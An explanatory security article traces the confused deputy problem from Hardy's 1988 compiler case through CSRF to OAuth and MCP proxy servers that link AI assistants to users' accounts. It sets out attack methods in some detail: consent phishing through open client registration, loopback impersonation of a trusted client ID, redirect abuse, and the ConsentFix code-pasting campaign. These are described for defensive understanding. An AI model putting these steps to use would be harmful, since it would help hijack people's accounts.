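# The confused deputy problem in AI agents and tool proxies, and the per-client consent registry

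## How an AI application gets access to a user's account through a proxy

A confused deputy is a program that someone misleads into using its authority to do something they aren't allowed to do themselves. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, using the example of a compiler, and since 2025 it has reappeared in servers that connect AI assistants to people's online accounts. Such a server often connects many assistants to one outside service. If it is badly built, it can give an attacker's program the access that a user meant for their own assistant, through nearly the same steps as a legitimate login.

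### The parties

The user has an account with a company's service, which might hold code, files or payment records. The user's browser is also a party, because much of the login passes through it. The service and the upstream authorization server are both beyond the proxy, as seen from the user's application, which is what "upstream" means. The authorization server logs the user in and grants access to the service.

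The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is an open protocol that AI applications use to call outside tools and data sources. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes three roles in MCP. The host is the AI application a person uses, the MCP client is the software inside the host that connects to a tool server, and the MCP server is the program that offers the tools. A host can run several MCP clients at once (Model Context Protocol, *Architecture*, 2026). In a typical exchange, the language model receives descriptions of the available tools and picks one, the MCP client sends the call, and the MCP server carries it out and returns the result.

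A Model Context Protocol (MCP) proxy server is an MCP server that passes calls from MCP clients on to another company's service. According to the protocol's security guidance, its distinguishing feature is that it acts as a single client of that service, however many MCP clients connect to it.

### The authorization code flow

OAuth is the standard for letting a program act on a user's account at another service without the user's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives the example of a woman who wants a printing service to fetch her pictures from a photo-sharing site. If she gave the printing service her password, it would have full access to her account, and she could cut it off only by changing the password, which would also cut off every other program that uses it. Under OAuth, the printing service instead gets an access token, a separate credential that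 limits what it can access and for how long. MCP builds on OAuth 2.1, which was still a draft in October 2026.

The program that asks for access is called the client. Before it can ask, it needs a client ID, the public identifier for its record at the authorization server. The record holds details such as the program's name and its permitted return addresses. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) notes that the client ID is not a secret and forbids servers from treating it alone as proof of identity.

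A login starts when the client sends the user's browser to the authorization server. The request URL contains the client ID, a redirect URI, a scope, a state value and a PKCE challenge.

The redirect URI is the address where the authorization server sends the browser after approval, with the authorization code attached. Whoever controls that address receives the code, so the server must compare the redirect URI, character by character, with the addresses on the client's record and refuse any that differ. There is one exception, for programs on the user's own machine. They listen on a loopback address, which leads back to the same computer, and its port number may change from one login to the next.

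The scope is a list of permissions. For instance, it might let the client read a user's repositories but not change them. Each authorization server defines its own permission names and may grant less than the client requested.

The authorization server now logs the user in. The user enters a password only here, and the client never receives it. The server then presents a consent page, which normally names the client and the permissions and asks the user to allow or refuse. Hardt and colleagues let the server skip this page, but advise it to consider first how confident it can be of the client's identity. GitHub, for example, does not show the page again to a user who has already granted an application some permissions if a new request lists no scope. According to GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps*, the application receives the earlier permissions again. This is reasonable as long as each client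 ID stands for one program.

After the user approves, the browser goes to the redirect URI with an authorization code, which is short-lived and works only once. Hardt and colleagues recommend a lifetime of at most ten minutes. To get access to the account, the client must send the code directly to the authorization server, outside the browser, and receive an access token in return. This keeps the token out of the browser, where others might read it.

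The state value and PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) protect these steps. The state value is a random string that the client generates and remembers for that browser, and the authorization server returns it unchanged with the code. If the returned value does not match, someone else began the request and the client should stop. PKCE protects the code. For each login, the client generates a fresh random string of 43 to 128 characters, the code verifier, and puts only its SHA-256 hash, the code challenge, into the opening request. When the client redeems the code, it also sends the verifier, which the server hashes and compares with the challenge. A thief who intercepts the code has no practical way to recover the verifier from the hash, so they cannot redeem the code.

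Hardt and colleagues make PKCE compulsory for almost all clients, and they let a client that uses it rely on PKCE instead of a state value to defend against forged responses. PKCE establishes that the same program began and finished the request, but not that the user meant to approve that program.

The client then attaches the access token to every request it makes to the service. Ordinary access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them.

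### Why MCP proxies exist

An AI application can get access to a user's account without a proxy. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the MCP client is the OAuth client, the MCP server checks tokens, and an authorization server issues them. If the company behind the service ran its own MCP server and its authorization server accepted MCP clients directly, the user would need to log in only once.

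To get a client ID, a developer usually opens an account on the authorization server's website, accepts the terms and registers the program by hand. This is manageable for a shop that offers login through two or three providers. But an AI application may connect to any MCP server whose address a user enters, and its developers cannot register in advance with every authorization server it might need. When MCP adopted OAuth in March 2025, it therefore recommended dynamic client registration, which lets a program obtain a client ID from a server automatically, without human review.

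Most established authorization servers do not offer dynamic registration. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth*, a security company's account of flaws in MCP servers, reports a test of 660 authorization endpoints, of which 27 (about 4%) supported it. The company does not explain how it chose the 660, so the exact percentage deserves some caution, but other evidence also suggests that support is uncommon. FastMCP's *OAuth proxy*, the documentation of a library for building MCP servers, lists GitHub, Google, Azure, AWS, Discord and Facebook among the providers without it. In July 2026, Cloudflare's *Static OAuth client credentials for MCP server portals* named Slack and GitHub as major providers whose MCP servers still lacked it.

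Some providers don't offer open registration because the endpoint invites spam, phishing and floods of requests. Obsidian Security suspects that most companies don't want to risk a working login system to support a new protocol. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) raises the more basic objection that open registration creates large numbers of anonymous clients with no developer or organisation accountable for what they do.

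One way around this is to register the application by hand. Cloudflare lets an administrator enter the client ID and secret of an application already registered with the provider. Under Model Context Protocol's *Client registration*, an MCP client should use these credentials first if it has them, and should ask the user to enter them as a last resort. This is manageable for a company with an IT department, but someone who only wants an assistant to read their repositories would first have to register as a software developer.

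A proxy spares users from registering with the provider themselves. Its operator registers once, by hand, and receives a static client ID, which the proxy uses with the provider for all the clients behind it. The proxy acts as an authorization server for MCP clients and offers them the dynamic registration that the provider does not. The *OAuth proxy* page in the documentation of another library, mcp-use, recommends the same design for providers, such as GitHub and Google, that don't support dynamic registration.

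The arrangement is common. Zhou and colleagues found 2,428 live MCP servers that used OAuth, of which 1,118 (46%) advertised dynamic registration. The team could test 119 of these from start to finish, and 81 of them also logged in to an upstream service. The team selected only servers that offered dynamic registration, so this proportion can't be generalized to all MCP servers. Still, the 46% among MCP servers, compared with 4% in Obsidian Security's test, is roughly what one would expect if proxies were supplying the dynamic registration that providers don't offer. MCP deprecated dynamic registration in July 2026 in favour of client IDs that are web addresses, but kept it for compatibility with older servers.

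### Ana connects her assistant

Ana keeps her code at Codebarn, a code-hosting service with its own authorization server. She wants Quill, an AI assistant she uses on her laptop, to look through her repositories. A small company runs RepoBridge, an MCP proxy server for Codebarn. These names are invented, but the steps follow the flow that Obsidian Security and FastMCP describe.

Some months earlier, RepoBridge's operator had manually registered it with Codebarn. Codebarn issued the static client ID rb-1 and a client secret, and recorded RepoBridge's callback address as the redirect URI.

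1. Ana enters RepoBridge's address in Quill. Quill's MCP client sends a first request without a token. RepoBridge refuses it and replies with directions to the authorization server, which in this case is RepoBridge itself.
2. Quill registers automatically. It sends its name and a redirect URI on Ana's laptop, and RepoBridge returns the client ID c-41. Nobody at RepoBridge looks at the registration.
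3. Quill generates a state value and a PKCE verifier, then opens Ana's browser at RepoBridge with a request from c-41 to read her repositories.
4. RepoBridge stores the request and writes a new one of its own. The new request carries rb-1, RepoBridge's callback address, a fresh state value and a fresh PKCE challenge. RepoBridge notes that this state value belongs to the request from c-41 and sends Ana's browser on to Codebarn. (FastMCP by default shows a consent page of its own before this point. RepoBridge is a simpler proxy and has none.)
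5. Codebarn logs Ana in and shows its consent page, which asks whether RepoBridge may read her repositories. Quill's name does not appear, because Codebarn has received only rb-1. Ana approves, and Codebarn sets a cookie in her browser that records her consent for rb-1.
6. Codebarn sends the browser to RepoBridge's callback address with an authorization code. RepoBridge checks the state value, then redeems the code with its client secret and its own PKCE verifier. It now holds an access token for Ana's Codebarn account.
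7. RepoBridge finds the request from c-41 that it stored, creates an authorization code of its own and sends the browser to Quill's redirect URI with that code and Quill's state value.
8. Quill checks the state value and redeems the code at RepoBridge with its PKCE verifier. RepoBridge issues Quill an access token that is good only at RepoBridge.

Ana has clicked "allow" once and typed one password, but two complete OAuth logins have taken place, one inside the other.

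| | Between Quill and RepoBridge | Between RepoBridge and Codebarn |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Quill | RepoBridge |
| Client ID | c-41, from dynamic registration | rb-1, from manual registration |
| Authorization server | RepoBridge | Codebarn |
| Redirect URI | an address on Ana's laptop | RepoBridge's callback address |
| Resulting token | RepoBridge token, which Quill keeps | Codebarn token, which RepoBridge keeps |

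When Ana asks Quill which of her projects have open bug reports, Quill calls a RepoBridge tool and attaches the RepoBridge token. RepoBridge checks the token, looks up the matching Codebarn token and uses that to query Codebarn. In FastMCP's version, the client's token contains an identifier that points to the upstream token in the proxy's encrypted storage.

Obsidian Security found some proxies that hand the upstream token straight to the MCP client. MCP forbids this. A server may accept only tokens issued for itself and may not pass on any others. When a proxy keeps the two tokens separate, Quill never gets the Codebarn token, so a leak from the laptop does not expose it. But anyone who gets hold of a RepoBridge token in Ana's name can still read her repositories through RepoBridge's tools, without the Codebarn token.

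RepoBridge alone decides which programs receive such a token. Codebarn has recorded only that Ana approved rb-1, and its record doesn't mention Quill or c-41. The next program that registers with RepoBridge will also reach Codebarn as rb-1.

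## The original confused deputy of 1988 and its return on the web

RepoBridge uses a single identity at Codebarn for every program that connects to it. Norm Hardy came across a program in a similar position around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), he calls his account of the episode nearly true, with inessential details changed.

### The compiler and the billing file

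Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can execute. The compiler was in a system directory called SYSX, and anyone who ran it could name a file to receive optional debugging output. Tymshare had also modified the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to (SYSX)STAT, a file in the same directory. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to any file in its home directory.

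SYSX also contained (SYSX)BILL, the file with the billing information. A user learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. When the compiler asked to write to it, the operating system found that the compiler had the license and opened the file. The debugging output overwrote the billing information.

Every permission check had passed, because the user was allowed to run the compiler and choose an output file, and the compiler was allowed to write in SYSX. Nobody had stolen a password or broken the operating system, and Hardy couldn't find a faulty line in the compiler. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until Tymshare added the license. To notice the problem, someone would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file.

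Hardy considers several repairs. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but that directory name didn't exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some people with legitimate access to SYSX might want their output in it. It could refuse only (SYSX)BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

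A narrower license that covered only (SYSX)STAT would have saved the billing file, but a user could then have destroyed the statistics by naming (SYSX)STAT as the output file. Hardy reminds readers who want another solution that the statistics file needs protection too. Simplified versions of the story, in which the compiler writes the billing file as part of its job, omit this detail. In *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy* (2026), a mailing-list thread, Alan Karp, who works on AI agent safety, lists least privilege (giving a program only the rights it needs) among the supposed cures that don't address the problem.

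Hardy explained that the compiler had authority from two sources, its license and the rights of the user who ran it. It was supposed to use the license to write the statistics and the user's rights to write debugging output to the user's files. But a request to open a file contained only a name, so the compiler could not specify which authority it was using, and the operating system granted the request if either source was sufficient.

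Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats", choosing which of its two authorities to use before it made a request. If the compiler chose the user's authority for the debugging output, a request to open (SYSX)BILL would fail. This solved the original case, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and others relied on rights unrelated to files. The rules for opening a file also became complicated. When Hardy last wrote them down, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Each new permission made some previously safe program unsafe, and each new restriction broke a legitimate one.

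### Capabilities and access lists

Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference to an object that also carries the right to use it. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for (SYSX)STAT, which the compiler would use to write statistics. A user who wanted debugging output would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would use that capability to write the output. A user without a capability for (SYSX)BILL could not direct debugging output there by supplying the file's name.

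Something similar happens when a Unix user redirects a program's output to a file. The command shell opens the file with the user's rights and passes the open file to the program, so the program needs neither the file's name nor its own permission to open it.

Most systems use access lists instead. An access list belongs to a resource and records who may do what with it. On paper the two designs look interchangeable, because both can be read off the same table. For Hardy's case it would be:

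| | (SYSX)STAT | (SYSX)BILL | The user's own file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler's license | write | write | none |
| User | none | none | write |

Access lists store the columns of the access matrix, and capabilities store its rows. Miller, Yee and Shapiro argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003) that the two are not equivalent in practice. Under access lists, a program refers to a file by a name that conveys no rights, and the system looks up the rights separately. One party can therefore choose the file while another's authority opens it. A capability prevents this because it both identifies the file and grants the right to use it.

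They also popularised the term ambient authority, for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a door that opens by itself if it recognises the person in front of it, whereas a person with keys must choose one. But someone who tries every key on the ring until one works has the same problem as the compiler, so removing ambient authority doesn't guarantee safety. RepoBridge holds a similar ring of keys, with a Codebarn token for each user who has logged in, and it must pick the right one for each request.

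Hardy had a stake in the argument for capabilities, having become by 1988 senior architect at Key Logic, the company behind the capability-based operating system KeyKOS. Hardy reports that capability systems were smaller than comparable access-list systems and performed excellently, but the paper includes no measurements. It also warns that systems which added capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes got the disadvantages of both. That makes the remedy hard to adopt in an existing system, and the web already relied heavily on ambient authority by the time these arguments reached it.

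### A formal definition

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, defines the problem in terms of privileges. A privilege (o, r) is the right to perform operation o on resource r, and Priv(X) is the set of privileges that X has. A confused deputy occurs when there are a user U, a deputy D and a privilege (o, r) such that:

1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U), so the user lacks the privilege.
2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D), so the deputy has it.
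3. U sends a request to D.
4. As a consequence of the request, D performs o on r.

In Hardy's story, U is the customer, D is the compiler and (o, r) is the right to write (SYSX)BILL. The customer lacked that right, but the compiler had it through its license. When the customer ran the compiler with that file name, the compiler wrote the file.

Taken literally, though, the four conditions also cover the compiler's intended work of writing statistics to (SYSX)STAT. As with (SYSX)BILL, the customer lacks the right to write to the file, the compiler has it, and running the compiler causes the write.

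Gallo therefore refines the definition. A deputy is confused when the request designates the target and the requester was not entitled to *cause* the action. Someone can be entitled to cause an action without being entitled to perform it. A shopper can't move money between banks, but is entitled to cause a payment from their own account, so a payment gateway that makes the transfer isn't confused. Nor is the compiler confused when it writes to the statistics file, because the request doesn't choose that file. It is confused when it overwrites the billing file, because the request names that file and the user wasn't entitled to cause the write.

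Karp prefers a shorter version: "A confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else." It is easier to remember, but it could also describe the payment gateway, so entitlement still matters. Quill can't read Ana's repositories at Codebarn directly, but it may cause RepoBridge to read them because she has approved it. A program she never approved may not cause RepoBridge to read them, even though its requests would also reach Codebarn under rb-1.

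### The browser as a deputy

After a user logs in, a website usually stores a small value called a cookie in the browser, which sends it back with later requests to that site. Traditionally, the browser did this even when a page from another site had created the request.

Suppose Ana is logged in to Codebarn and opens a page on an unrelated site. That page can submit a form to Codebarn without her noticing. If her browser adds the Codebarn cookie, Codebarn receives what looks like an ordinary request from Ana and may, for example, give a stranger access to one of her projects. In this attack, called cross-site request forgery (CSRF), the attacker never sees Ana's cookie or password.

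In August 2000, Kragen Sitaker made one of the earliest diagnoses of confused deputies on the web, according to a reading list by Mark Miller, a co-author of the 2003 paper on capabilities. *The Confused Deputy rides again!*, an essay on the Waterken site of Tyler Close, who worked at HP Labs, sets out the parallel with the compiler. The browser acts for the user, with the user's logins, and also for each website whose pages it displays. A request doesn't show which of them the browser is acting for. In Gallo's terms, U is the attacker's site, D is Ana's browser, and the privilege is the right to change her Codebarn project.

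The most common defence is to put an unguessable secret in the site's own form and reject any submission without it. Another site can make the browser send a form to Codebarn, but it can't include a secret it doesn't know. According to Close's essay, this moves the application from ambient to explicit authority, because the cookie alone is no longer enough. OAuth's state value serves a related purpose during login. Browsers have also begun to withhold some cookies from requests that other sites compose, which makes the attack harder.

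The secret in the form does not stop clickjacking, in which an attacker loads the real page invisibly over, say, a game, so that the user's clicks land on the page's buttons. The real page already contains the secret. Close proposes putting an unguessable secret in the page's address as well, so that an attacker can't load the page. *Web-key* (Close, 2008) develops this into a general scheme in which a web address serves as a permission that people can pass on. However, anyone who obtains the address also obtains the permission.

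### Can access lists avoid the problem?

Close went further in *ACLs Don't* (2009), claiming that access control lists (ACLs) can't make correct decisions when more than two parties are involved, because the information the lists need is lost from one message to the next. Close names CSRF and clickjacking as attacks that exploit this error. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading academic conference, rejected the paper.

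If Ana sends a request straight to a server, the server can look her up on its list, so it checks the party that wants the action. If she asks a deputy to send the request, the server checks the deputy instead. The deputy may well be on the list, but the server has no information about who chose the target or whether that person was entitled to it, and a more accurate check of the deputy's identity would not provide any.

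An example in Close (2010) shows that an attacker can steal data this way as well as change it. A client copies a file by reading from one web address and writing to another, both supplied by a storage service. A malicious service could supply, as the source, the address of a private document elsewhere that the client, but not the service, is allowed to read. The document owner's server would treat the client's request as legitimate, and the client would deliver the document to the attacker.

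The example came out of a dispute over CORS (cross-origin resource sharing), a standard that lets a page from one site read data from another if the second site allows it. The second site can decide based on the request's origin, which is the site the requesting page came from. Close (2009) objected that if access depends on the origin, a site cannot safely pass on an identifier it received from a third party. Miller (2009) made the same complaint about using the origin as a defence against CSRF, and said that this defence only moved the problem around.

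Others in the standards group were unconvinced. Hickson (2009) asked for a concrete attack and didn't see how Hardy's article applied. Adam Barth, who had proposed the origin defence, doubted a mailing list could settle a difference in security philosophy going back to the 1970s. Maciej Stachowiak of Apple pointed out that the papers Miller cited mostly showed that capability systems could do certain things, not that they were better in general. Miller replied that critics had not answered the capability camp's analysis of confused deputies. Two years later Hill (2011), co-chair of the group that had taken over the work, thought the debate had mixed up several issues and that the current design of CORS had addressed many of them.

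Hickson's request was reasonable, and Close's storage example is a fair answer to it. But the "can't" in Close's claim applies to plain access lists, which decide based only on who sends the request and what they want to do. Real systems can use more information, such as the secret in a web form. Java could also check the permissions of all the code in the chain of calls that led to a sensitive operation, though the check could miss code that had influenced the data and then finished. Gallo proves more generally that if two requests involve the same privilege and differ only in what caused them, a system can allow one and refuse the other only if its decision takes some account of the cause.

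A deputy could also look up the requester's rights before it acts. Karp objects that the deputy often shouldn't know those rights, and that in fields such as health care it may be illegal for it to know them. This seems a good objection to requiring every deputy to do the lookup, but a weak one where the deputy keeps its own record of what each user has approved.

Capabilities don't prevent every confused deputy attack either. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) tests them in a small programming language built for the purpose. It defines a program as safe if, for every protected location, the attacker either can't influence what ends up there or could have written it directly. Capabilities stopped the compiler attack because the attacker could never obtain a reference to the billing file. They did not stop an attack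 in which the deputy already had the reference and the attacker supplied only the content. The paper compares this to a web server that copies a visitor's malicious input into a database the visitor can't write to.

Capabilities did prevent every attack in programs that met certain restrictions, but those restrictions made the language useless for almost all practical purposes. Rajani and colleagues instead propose labeling each value with the least trusted party that influenced it, and blocking writes that would carry a low-trust value into a protected place. The full version works without the restrictions but requires more checking while the program runs. Programmers must still mark exceptions, such as a customer's bill, whose size legitimately depends on the customer's source code.

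The database case meets Gallo's original four conditions for a confused deputy. It does not meet the refined version, because the attacker chose the content but the server determined where it went.

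## What an OAuth client ID proves about the software that presents it

The client ID rb-1 identifies a record at Codebarn. It doesn't show that RepoBridge sent the request, because anyone who has seen the ID can put it in their own request. Authenticating RepoBridge takes something more, such as a secret or a key that only the real RepoBridge holds.

### Public and confidential clients

The Internet Engineering Task Force's core OAuth 2.0 standard, *RFC 6749* (Hardt, 2012), divides clients into two types. A confidential client can keep a credential secret, typically because it runs on a web server that few people can access. A public client, such as an installed app or code in a web page, can't keep a secret because it runs on the user's own device, and anyone who has a copy of the program can take it apart. If every copy of an app contains the same secret, a user who extracts it from one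 copy has the secret for all of them. *OAuth 2.0 for Native Apps* (Denniss and Bradley, 2017) therefore requires a server that still demands such a secret to treat the app as a public client and not accept the secret as proof of identity.

Each copy of an installed app can have its own secret, and Denniss and Bradley mention dynamic registration as a way to arrange this. If RepoBridge had issued Quill a secret along with c-41, it could later establish that the same installation had come back, but not that the installation was Quill, since nobody had checked that at registration.

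Even a confidential client usually doesn't authenticate until it redeems the code directly with the server, using its secret. The opening request passes through the user's browser and identifies the client only by its ID, so when Codebarn shows Ana its consent page for rb-1, it has not yet authenticated the client. She is protected because the code goes to RepoBridge's callback address and is useless without RepoBridge's secret. Some OAuth extensions let a client authenticate the opening request too. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) allows a server that can verify the request this way to trust the redirect URI without further checks.

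The login provider Okta (2022) defines client impersonation as one client pretending to be another, usually to gain capabilities that other clients don't have. An approval the user has already given is one such capability.

### Why servers remember consent

Access tokens expire, often within hours. A server can give the client a refresh token, a longer-lived credential for getting new access tokens, but Lodderstedt and colleagues tell servers to weigh the risk first. Without a refresh token, the client has to send the user through the login again. The server may use cookies and persistent grants to make this less tiresome. A persistent grant is a stored record that a user has approved a certain client ID for certain permissions. When the server finds a matching grant, it can skip the consent page and return an authorization code at once.

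Asking for consent every time also has a drawback, because people stop reading a page they see repeatedly. *Evolution not Revolution*, Parecki's slides on MCP and OAuth, lists "click-through fatigue" as one of the three problems that AI agents bring to OAuth.

But the stored approval is attached to a client ID, so it is only as reliable as the evidence that the same program is using that ID. Hardt says that a server should not approve repeated requests automatically unless it authenticates the client or otherwise ensures that the requests come from the original client. In these documents, "should not" allows exceptions for a good reason. In a passage on forged requests, Hardt also sets an absolute requirement that a malicious client must not be able to obtain authorization without the user's awareness and explicit consent. A server that automatically approves a public client can hardly guarantee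 this.

Denniss and Bradley apply the rule to installed apps. Unless the server can prove the client's identity, it should handle the request as if the user had never approved anything. They let servers accept certain return addresses as proof. Some operating systems allow an app to claim web addresses in a domain that its developer controls, and then open the app whenever the browser reaches one of them. The operating system thus vouches for the app that receives the code. Other return addresses offer much less:

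| Type of client | Who receives the code | May an earlier approval count? |
|---|---|---|
| Web application with a secret | the server at the registered web address | yes, because the client can authenticate |
| App with a claimed web address | the app that the operating system has matched to the domain | yes, if the server accepts this as proof |
| App with its own address scheme (such as one beginning "com.example.app:") | any app that has registered the same scheme | no, the server should ask again |
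| Desktop app with a loopback address | any program listening on that port | no, the server should ask again |

RepoBridge belongs in the first row. Codebarn followed these rules when it stored Ana's consent for rb-1, even though the client secret does not identify which program behind RepoBridge asked for access.

### Names that clients choose for themselves

An impostor can also copy a client's name instead of its ID. This is harder where a person registers each client by hand. *Weaponize the MCP*, a security write-up by hi120ki, notes that Google asks for a company name, a domain, contact details and links to a privacy policy and terms of service. With dynamic registration, usually nobody verifies the information a client submits.

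*OAuth 2.0 Dynamic Client Registration Protocol* (Richer, 2015) requires servers to treat a client's description of itself as self-asserted, and gives the example of a rogue client that uses the name and logo of a legitimate one. In an example from Parecki (2026), two apps have different client IDs but both call themselves Acme Wallet and supply the same logo, so their consent screens are identical. Parecki's slides include a similar example, a registration request from a client that names itself "Claude" and links to that assistant's logo.

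An attacker who copies a client's ID can inherit whatever the user has already approved for that client. If the attacker copies only the name, the new ID has no approvals, so the server will normally show its consent page and the attacker needs the user to click to approve. A user who checks only the name will see nothing wrong with the page.

Richer suggests some checks:

- The server could warn the user if the logo and the redirect URI are on different domains.
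- It could refuse a registration that reuses a known software identifier with different redirect URIs.
- It could warn users about every dynamically registered client, especially one that is new or that nobody has yet approved.

The domain check does little for desktop applications. Quill's redirect URI points to Ana's laptop, so it would never match the domain of Quill's logo, and the warning would appear for the real Quill as well as for a fake.

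A client can also present a software statement, a description signed by another party. Richer cautions that in most cases this is not enough to fully identify the software. The signature can show who vouched for the description, but another program might present the same statement.

hi120ki describes how an attacker could use open registration for what security people call consent phishing. The attacker registers a client, sends the victim a link to the real service's login page and waits for a click on "approve". The domain is genuine and so is the login, so a passkey, which normally defeats fake login pages, makes no difference. PKCE doesn't help either, because the attacker began the request and has the verifier. If the service disables the client, the attacker can register another within moments. The write-up names Atlassian and Notion as services that already offered unauthenticated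 registration for MCP.

Its most useful suggestion is probably to limit what such clients can ask for. A service could refuse to let them change passwords or transfer money, even if the user approves. That limits the damage from a mistaken approval without requiring the user to spot the fake client.

In August 2025, the Model Context Protocol project's goals for better client registration included giving servers a way to trust a client's name and redirect URL. The project later adopted client IDs based on web addresses, partly to meet this goal.

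### Correctly registered clients used for phishing

An attacker's client can be useful even if the user refuses it. An authorization server sends browsers to other websites as part of its normal work, and people tend to trust a link that begins at a service they know. Lodderstedt and colleagues describe three ways to exploit this after registering a client whose redirect URI leads to a phishing site:

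1. The attacker sends a request with a deliberate error, such as an invalid scope. The server reports the error by sending the browser to the client's redirect URI, which is the phishing site.
2. The attacker sends a valid request. The user becomes suspicious and declines, and the server reports the refusal by sending the browser to the same address.
3. The attacker asks for a silent login, in which the server must answer without showing the user anything. The browser goes straight to the phishing site.

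Exact redirect matching does not stop the attacker, who registered the address. Lodderstedt and colleagues require the server to log the user in before redirecting, except in a silent login, and to assess whether it can trust the address. The server should redirect automatically only if it trusts the address. Otherwise, it may explain the situation and let the user decide.

In *MCP DCR redirect urls as open redirectors*, posted to the OAuth working group's mailing list during a security review of MCP servers, Parad (2025) argued that an MCP server with open registration is bound to become an open redirector, a site that will forward a browser anywhere, unless it keeps a list of approved clients. Aaron Parecki replied that existing guidance already covered the problem, and that forwarding someone after they click something is very different from forwarding them automatically. Parad agreed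 that a click greatly reduces the impact but doubted that many providers were thinking about it.

Both points seem right. The guidance is adequate, but a developer who followed the basic OAuth flow will have written code that returns errors to the redirect URI, which was mostly harmless when clients were registered manually.

### Impersonation on the user's own machine

Suppose Quill's maker had registered it directly with Codebarn, and every copy contained the client ID quill-app. Ana approved Quill last month. She now installs a free game that contains hostile code.

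The game opens Ana's browser at Codebarn with a request that uses the client ID quill-app. The redirect URI is Quill's usual loopback address, but with a port on which the game is listening. Codebarn must accept this, because the exact-match rule doesn't cover the port in a loopback address. If Codebarn remembers consent for quill-app, it skips the consent page and sends the code to the game. Ana may see a tab open and close. The game made the PKCE verifier, so it can redeem the code and read her repositories.

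If Codebarn follows the standards and asks again, the page will name Quill as the requester. That is an improvement, because Ana might wonder why Quill is asking for access while she installs a game. But she has no way to check.

A token is useful even to an attacker who can already run a program on Ana's laptop. The game may be able to read her files and perhaps her browser's cookies, but a token also works from the attacker's own computers and may keep working after Ana deletes the game.

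Redirect matching and PKCE each address a different attack, and neither was designed to stop this one:

| Attack | Exact redirect matching | PKCE |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker uses a trusted client ID with a return address on the attacker's own website | stops it | doesn't, because the attacker made the verifier |
| A program on the same device intercepts the code from a request that the real app began | doesn't | stops it |
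| A program on the same device copies the client ID and begins its own request | doesn't | doesn't |
| An attacker registers a new client under a copied name | doesn't | doesn't |

The first row holds only if the matching is exact. Lodderstedt and colleagues describe servers that let clients register a pattern, such as one that matches any subdomain of a site. A careless implementation may let the wildcard match any text and accept an address on an attacker's domain. Even a correct implementation fails if the attacker gains control of a forgotten subdomain. If the server also approves known clients automatically, the user doesn't have to click anything on its pages.

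Hardt had already noted that a valid redirect URI doesn't establish the client's identity when the server asks for the user's approval, though it can keep the server from delivering credentials to a counterfeit client afterwards. That protection is weak with a loopback address, because all programs on the machine share the address.

MCP applications on laptops typically receive their authorization codes at a localhost address. According to the Model Context Protocol, client IDs based on web addresses can't prevent localhost impersonation by themselves. Its *Authorization Security Considerations* requires a server to clearly show the hostname of the redirect URI during authorization. The server should also show a warning if the client has only localhost addresses, and may require further proof of what the software is. Showing the hostname helps against a remote impostor, whose own domain would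 appear on the page, but not against a local one, because the page would show "localhost" for both the real app and the fake.

### ConsentFix

In December 2025, Push Security, which sells browser protection, reported a phishing campaign against several of its customers. The attackers used the client ID of Azure CLI, Microsoft's command-line tool for managing its cloud services, and needed no program on the victim's machine.

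*ConsentFix* (Jennings, 2025) describes an attack in which victims arrived through Google Search at mostly legitimate websites that the attackers had broken into. A fake "verify you are human" check required an email address and continued only if its domain was on a list of targets. The victim then saw a sign-in button that opened Microsoft's real login page with a request in Azure CLI's name. Someone already logged in only had to pick their account.

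Microsoft then sent the browser to a localhost address, as it would for the real tool. Azure CLI was not running there, so the page failed to load, but the address bar now contained the authorization code. The fake check told the victim to paste the whole address back into its own page. With the code, the attackers could complete the login as Azure CLI and take over the Microsoft account. They needed no client secret because Azure CLI is a public client.

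The request passed the protocol's checks because the client ID was genuine and the return address was one that Azure CLI may use. PKCE did not stop the attackers, since they had started the request themselves.

Many organisations now restrict which outside applications their staff can connect to Microsoft accounts. According to Jennings, these restrictions don't cover Microsoft's own applications, which every organisation's account system trusts by default and which administrators can't delete or block. Using Azure CLI's ID gave the attackers these advantages, which a newly registered client under the same name would not have had.

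A follow-up, *ConsentFix debrief* (Green, 2026), lists eleven Microsoft applications, including Teams and Visual Studio Code, that were open to the same technique and exempt from some of the access rules that organisations set. It also reports an apparent link to APT29, a hacking group affiliated with the Russian state, and a resemblance to an earlier campaign that the security company Volexity found. In that campaign, the attackers persuaded victims by email to open the Microsoft link and send back the resulting address.

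The link to APT29 is based on Push Security's own tracking and on researchers it doesn't name, so it is less certain than the technique, which others have confirmed. Within days, the security researcher John Hammond built a smoother version in which the victim drags the address into the page, and NVISO's *ConsentFix (a.k.a. AuthCodeFix)* (2026) describes the same steps. Push Security says it blocked the attack before its customers could interact with it, and gives no figure for accounts taken over elsewhere.

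*Protecting OAuth code flows against browser-swap attacks*, from the authorization server vendor Connect2id, places ConsentFix in a class of attack that researchers described in theory in 2022. In these attacks, the attacker starts a login on one device, gets the victim to complete it in another browser, and then obtains the unused authorization code. Connect2id says that Microsoft could not have distinguished these requests from legitimate ones, and that OAuth has no reliable defence that works for every kind of client.

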